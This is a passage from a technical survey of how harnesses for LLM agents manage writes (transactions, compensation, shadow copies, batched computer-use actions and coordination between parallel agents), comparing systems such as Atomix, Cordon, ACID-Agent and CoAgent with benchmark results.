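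Reversing a write later means running a second action that counteracts it, such as a refund after a charge. This is called compensation, and since 1987 database researchers have called a chain of steps with such compensating actions a saga. Compensation works only if some service will accept the second action and that action reaches everything the first one affected.

An email fails the second condition. Before sending it, the shop can delete the message from its own system without leaving a trace. Afterwards, the customer has a copy in a mailbox that the shop doesn't control and may have read it. The shop can send a correction, but the customer will then have received both messages. A harness can therefore delay an email indefinitely, but it can't roll the email back after it is sent.

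Delaying actions also limits what a transaction can include. If the assistant needs to ask a supplier whether the large jacket is available, it has to send the email before it can plan the next step. A transaction that holds back the email therefore can't include the work that depends on the reply.

### Three transaction systems

#### Atomix

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) handles each write according to its class. Reversible writes, such as refundable bookings, run immediately. Writes that the harness can buffer, such as changes to local files, wait until the transaction commits. Irreversible writes, such as emails and transfers, also wait, and the agent receives a notice that the call is queued.

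While a transaction is open, Atomix records what the agent reads and writes. The program that coordinates the agents then seals the transaction, after which Atomix rejects any additions. Sealing makes the footprint final, so Atomix can tell whether earlier work on the same resources is still unfinished. Each transaction *T* has a position *e*(*T*) in a common order, and each resource *r* has a marker, called its frontier, that advances to a position only when every earlier transaction touching *r* has finished. If *R*(*T*) is the set of resources that *T* read or wrote, *T* may commit only when

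frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every *r* in *R*(*T*).

If a step fails, or if another transaction has changed something the agent read, Atomix aborts the agent's transaction. It discards the writes it was holding and compensates for the ones that already ran, in reverse order of dependency. In the paper's example, an agent books a hotel, a flight and a car, then writes a confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and doesn't send the email.

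Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix and other recovery methods on the shop tasks of τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call. Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leftover effects or duplicates. Six other methods finished at most 7%. Another method, which returned to a saved checkpoint and replayed the work, finished 16 tasks (53%), so the test doesn't show a clear difference between it and Atomix.

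The methods did differ in a test with emails. In 500 trials the workflow had to abort, so its email should never have gone out. Atomix sent none of these emails, checkpoint replay sent 200, and compensation without holding anything back sent 400. In another 500 trials where the email was valid, every method delivered it. Two other methods that held emails back also sent none of the invalid ones, which suggests that holding emails back matters more than the rest of Atomix's design. Holding emails back also depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately put the email in the wrong class, 300 invalid messages went out.

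Holding writes back can delay information the agent needs, as the jacket example shows. The shop can't restore a cancelled order, so the cancellation counts as irreversible. Atomix would queue the cancellation but place the replacement order immediately, because a pending order is reversible. The agent wouldn't learn that the medium had shipped until the transaction committed, whereas under the single-write rule it would learn this in the first turn.

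At that point Atomix releases the queued writes one after another. If the cancellation goes first and fails, the replacement can still be canceled and the email discarded. If the email goes first and the cancellation then fails, the customer has already received a false message. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that Atomix can't make several irreversible writes succeed or fail together, since every service would have to support that. A developer can reduce the risk by adding a check just before the commit. Here, the check would look up the order again and block the transaction because the jacket had shipped.

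#### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts file changes into a shadow copy that the agent can read and test but nobody else can see. Messages, network requests and other outward actions go into an outbox. Before committing any of these, Cordon checks the whole set against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy. It also records which earlier results led to each file change or message.

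That record can reveal problems that no single call shows. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message to a team channel. Each step is reasonable, but the record shows that the message is based on logs containing the key.

Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows around risks of this kind. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 and detected another five too late, while Cordon stopped all 45. Because every workflow was designed to include such a risk, the result shows that Cordon works as intended but not how often it would be needed. Cordon didn't reduce the success rate on subsets of two ordinary benchmarks. The rate on τ-bench was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and the rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, was 100%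 in both cases.

Rolling back a failed step took a median of about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly in all 15 trials. Restoring the files with Git, a version-control program, left a median of 73 differences behind, and the agent could not continue correctly in any trial. When a clean-up command was added, the agent could continue in 12 of 15 trials, and a change in file permissions caused the other three failures.

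Cordon raised the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval, when every risky action was approved. Rejecting the risky actions reduced the average to 23.6 seconds, mainly because the harmful work stopped early.

Cordon suits coding agents well, because tests in the shadow copy return real results before anyone else sees the changes. It works less well for the jacket example, because the shop's web service has no shadow copy. All three writes would sit in the outbox, so the replacement wouldn't have an order number to put in the email.

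#### ACID-Agent

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies the idea to data analysis. Its system, ACID-Agent, works in units. In each unit, it explores the data, runs code and validates the result. To validate, it checks for execution errors, has a model review the work, and uses a small second model to estimate how well the evidence supports each decision. If a unit fails, the system discards that unit's files and its part of the conversation, keeps the feedback, and retries up to twice.

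On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, ACID-Agent scored 74.6% with a Qwen model, while Claude Code scored 64.0% with the same model. With GLM-5.2, the gap was smaller, at 77.4% against 74.2%, and the average cost per task rose from $0.12 to $0.61. In one of the benchmark's six subject areas, leaving failed attempts in the files and the conversation lowered the score from 90.0% to 78.3%.

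These tasks involved no emails, payments or orders. Discarding a failed attempt is harmless when the attempt only wrote files that the system can throw away. Discarding the attempt would be dangerous if the replacement order had timed out, because an agent with no memory of that attempt would have no reason to check whether the order exists.

| | What it holds back | When it commits | How it undoes |
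|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | Irreversible writes, and those it can buffer | When the footprint is final and earlier work on the same resources has finished | Discards held writes and compensates for the others |
| Cordon | File changes and all outward actions | When the whole task passes validation | Discards the shadow copy and the outbox |
| ACID-Agent | Results of each unit of analysis | When the unit passes validation | Discards the unit's files and context, then retries |

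#### Combining a transaction with the rule

A transaction can span several turns, so the agent can still make one write per turn inside it. The agent can then learn from each write that has run, and the harness can undo the reversible ones if a later step fails. If the harness holds writes back, limiting the agent to one per turn has no benefit until they run, because the agent learns only that each call is queued, not its outcome.

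Neither of them guarantees that the reasons for a write still hold when the transaction commits. He and Yu propose two standards. The strict one requires everything the agent relied on to be unchanged at commit. The weaker one allows changes if the write still satisfies the current rules given the current facts. If the stock of a part falls from 40 to 38 while an agent prepares an order, the order fails the strict standard but meets the weaker one if ordering the same quantity still makes sense. Under both standards, the system prevents further changes to those facts until the write is final. Their prototype blocked every conflict they injected and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per commit, which is small compared with the time a model takes to respond.

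### Several clicks from one screenshot

Some agents operate a computer the way a person does, by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. With one action per response, filling in a five-field form and pressing "Submit" would take at least six responses, so grouping actions is normal practice. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, says the harness should run every action in the model's list in order, then return a new screenshot. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* notes that Claude often makes several calls per turn. The infrastructure of *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast such agents work, also accepts batches.

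When a model plans several actions at once, the first action can change the screen that the next one depends on. For example, a click might open a dialog that covers the next button, so the next click would land on the dialog. *UFO2* (2025) describes a desktop automation system in which the model predicts a batch of likely steps in one response, each with a target control, an operation and a reason. The system checks each step against the live interface before running it, so it can stop when the interface has changed.

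A newer system, *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), gives similar instructions in its prompt. The agent should group the actions it can plan from one screenshot. If a step fails, the steps after it don't run. If some steps have run, the agent should inspect the screen and send only the remaining ones. It can also insert a step that waits for a particular window or text to appear, which helps when the interface is slow.

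These checks can confirm that a button is still there, but they can't establish whether the agent should still press it. Suppose the agent selects the large jacket in a web form and presses "Buy" in the same batch. Selecting the size raises the price from $80 to $95. The button hasn't moved, so the check passes, and the customer pays $95 for a purchase the agent planned when the page showed $80.

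Even an agent that takes one action at a time can act on an outdated screen. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) points out that most of these agents choose an action from a screenshot taken before or at the start of their reasoning, so the screen can change before they finish. The paper proposes updating the unfinished decision as new evidence arrives.

Most clicks don't count as writes here. Typing into a form usually changes nothing outside the computer until somebody submits it, so the agent can fill in all five fields in one batch, look at the completed form, and press the button in the next turn. That takes two responses instead of six, and the agent sees the $95 before it buys. But some pages save every change as the user types, and there the harness would have to treat each field as a write.

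### Conflicts between agents

The single-write rule restricts each agent separately, so two agents can obey it and still conflict. One agent might look up an order and cancel it while another looks up the same order and changes its delivery address. Each makes only one write, after reading a result.

Mohammadi and colleagues simulated this case with four agents working on the same orders. With no protection, the agents caused an average of 4.97 conflicts per run. Locking each call separately only reduced this to 4.91, because the lock is released between the lookup and the write. Atomix and a lock held for the whole workflow both prevented all conflicts in 100 runs, but the workflow lock makes every other agent wait while one agent's model generates its response.

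Giving each agent its own files or records isn't enough either. In the earlier server example, the two agents never wrote to the same thing, yet the second agent's trial copy ended up with the faulty image.

#### How CoAgent coordinates agents

Lyu and colleagues designed CoAgent around an ability that ordinary programs lack. A model can read about a change, judge whether it affects its plan, and repair only the part that it affects. CoAgent gives each agent a rank at the start, and aims for the result that the agents would have produced by working one at a time in that order. It follows three rules:

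- When an agent reads something, it sees changes by agents that rank before it, and not by those that rank after it.
- Writes take effect immediately. If a write by an earlier-ranked agent arrives late, CoAgent undoes the later-ranked writes to the same object and restores the proper order. If a later-ranked agent has simply replaced the whole value, CoAgent can record the late write without applying it.
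- If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the second agent, which decides whether it needs to repair anything.

Notifications go only from earlier ranks to later ones, because agents that react to each other's changes could keep correcting their work forever. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 8, one agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and another must set *y* to half of *x*. If both act at once, both values become 4. If each agent is then notified of the other's change and corrects its own work, both values become 2, then 1, and the agents never finish. With ranks, the first agent sets *x* to 4 and ignores later changes to *y*. The second agent is notified that *x* is 4, sets *y* to 2 and stops.

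To make writes reversible, each tool first saves what it needs to restore the old state. For example, a tool that deletes a database copies it first. Payments and emails can't be reversed, so CoAgent holds them until every earlier-ranked agent has finished.

Lyu and colleagues replayed the server example under five arrangements, and also measured their average speed on ten pairs of conflicting tasks:

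| Arrangement | Time in the server example | Correct result there | Average speed, ten task pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Yes | 1.00 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No | About 1.5 |
| Locks held until an agent finishes | 53.1 s | Yes | 1.04 |
| Check for conflicts, restart the losing agent | 63.7 s | Yes | 0.93 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Yes | 1.4 |

With locks, each agent waited for something the other held, and one had to start again. With the method that checks for conflicts, the second agent discarded about 32 seconds of work. Under CoAgent, the second agent learned that the image had changed and corrected that one setting in its trial copy, finishing the repair 6.4 seconds after the change.

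Over the ten pairs, uncoordinated agents got a correct result in only 13% of trials. CoAgent came within about 5% of running the agents one at a time and used 15% more tokens. Its errors came from agents that wrongly dismissed a notification as irrelevant, which happened in five of 100 trials. The researchers constructed the pairs to conflict, so the benefit would be smaller where agents rarely work on the same things.

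CoAgent would work well with the single-write rule. Its notifications reach an agent before the agent's next response, so an agent that makes one write per turn can consider them before choosing its next write. If an agent requests five writes in one response, it can't use a notification that arrives after the first write to reconsider the other four.

#### Parallel coding agents in practice

Current coding agents can split a task among helper agents, which often work in a shared folder. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 programming tasks each, once with helpers and once without, for 2,124 runs.

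Helpers raised token use to between 1.41 and 3.31 times the level without them, and average time increased in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. The effect on success depended on the size of the task. With helpers, Claude Code's success rate fell from 83% to 59% on SWE-bench Verified, where each task is a single repair. On LoopsBench, which has much longer projects, it rose from 7.1% to 21.4%, although that is a difference of only four tasks out of 28.

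Li and colleagues then read all 1,062 runs with helpers and found coordination problems in 650 of them. Of the 804 problems they recorded, 213 (26.5%) were concurrent writes, in which agents changed the same or related files without coordinating. In Codex, the share was 62.9%. In one run, Codex's main agent had written and built a program when a helper replaced two of its files with a different design. The main agent noticed and reconciled the two versions, and the program passed its test, so a recorded problem created extra work but didn't always cause a failure.

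Some conflicts involved things nobody thought of as part of the work. For example, two Claude Code helpers each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder for their own tests, so one continued testing with the other's files.

Limiting each helper to one write per turn would not have prevented these collisions. Counting the start of a helper with write tools as a write would have prevented the Codex collision, since the main agent couldn't have written anything until the helper reported back, but it would also have removed most of the parallel work. Separate folders prevent direct overwriting and keep the parallelism, but the work has to be merged afterwards, and the merge can still combine two designs that don't fit together.

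Most of the other problems did not involve writes. The two most common were spending too much of the available time on helpers (154 cases) and stopping helpers before they had finished (128 cases). Better control of writes would therefore address only some of the problems that arise when coding agents work in parallel.

### Methods and the failures they address

The table below compares these methods with the single-write rule and with three methods from earlier sections: serial execution, a separate admission check for approvals, and idempotency keys. "Late rejection" means a person refuses a write after a related write has run. "Partial failure" means some writes in a task succeed and others don't.

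The entries depend on correct labels and footprints, especially the entries for transactions and for coordination between agents. When Mohammadi and colleagues declared footprints that were too narrow, conflicts got through in 66 of 200 cases.

| Method | Ignorance of an earlier result | Conflicting writes | Late rejection | Partial failure | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-write rule | Prevents it if the result is informative and the agent reads it well | Helps within one agent, not between agents | Prevents it within one agent if the gate is on the write itself | Lets the agent change course, but undoes nothing | No protection |
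| Serial execution that stops at the first failure | Catches errors, but not unwelcome successes | Fixes the order, but not outdated arguments | Prevents it only if the harness waits for the decision and stops on a refusal | Skips later writes, but undoes nothing | No protection |
| Dependent calls in one turn | Passes on values, but the plan stays fixed | Orders calls with declared conflicts | Asks before the group runs, not between writes | Undoes nothing | No protection |
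| Transaction | Hides the results of writes it holds back | Prevents them if it also tracks other agents' work, as Atomix does | Holds irreversible writes and can undo others | Undoes reversible writes, but can't join several irreversible ones | Needs keys |
| Interface check before each action | Notices a changed screen, but not a changed meaning | Little protection | No protection | Stops partway and undoes nothing | No protection |
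| Coordination between agents, as in CoAgent | Reports other agents' changes | Repairs them if the agent judges the change correctly | No protection | Undoes misordered writes, not failed tasks | No protection |
| Separate admission check | No protection | No protection | Prevents it for writes that the developer has marked | Undoes nothing | Helps only if it recognizes repeated writes |
| Idempotency keys | No protection | No protection | No protection | Make it safe to resend an unfinished write | Prevent them if the service honours the keys |
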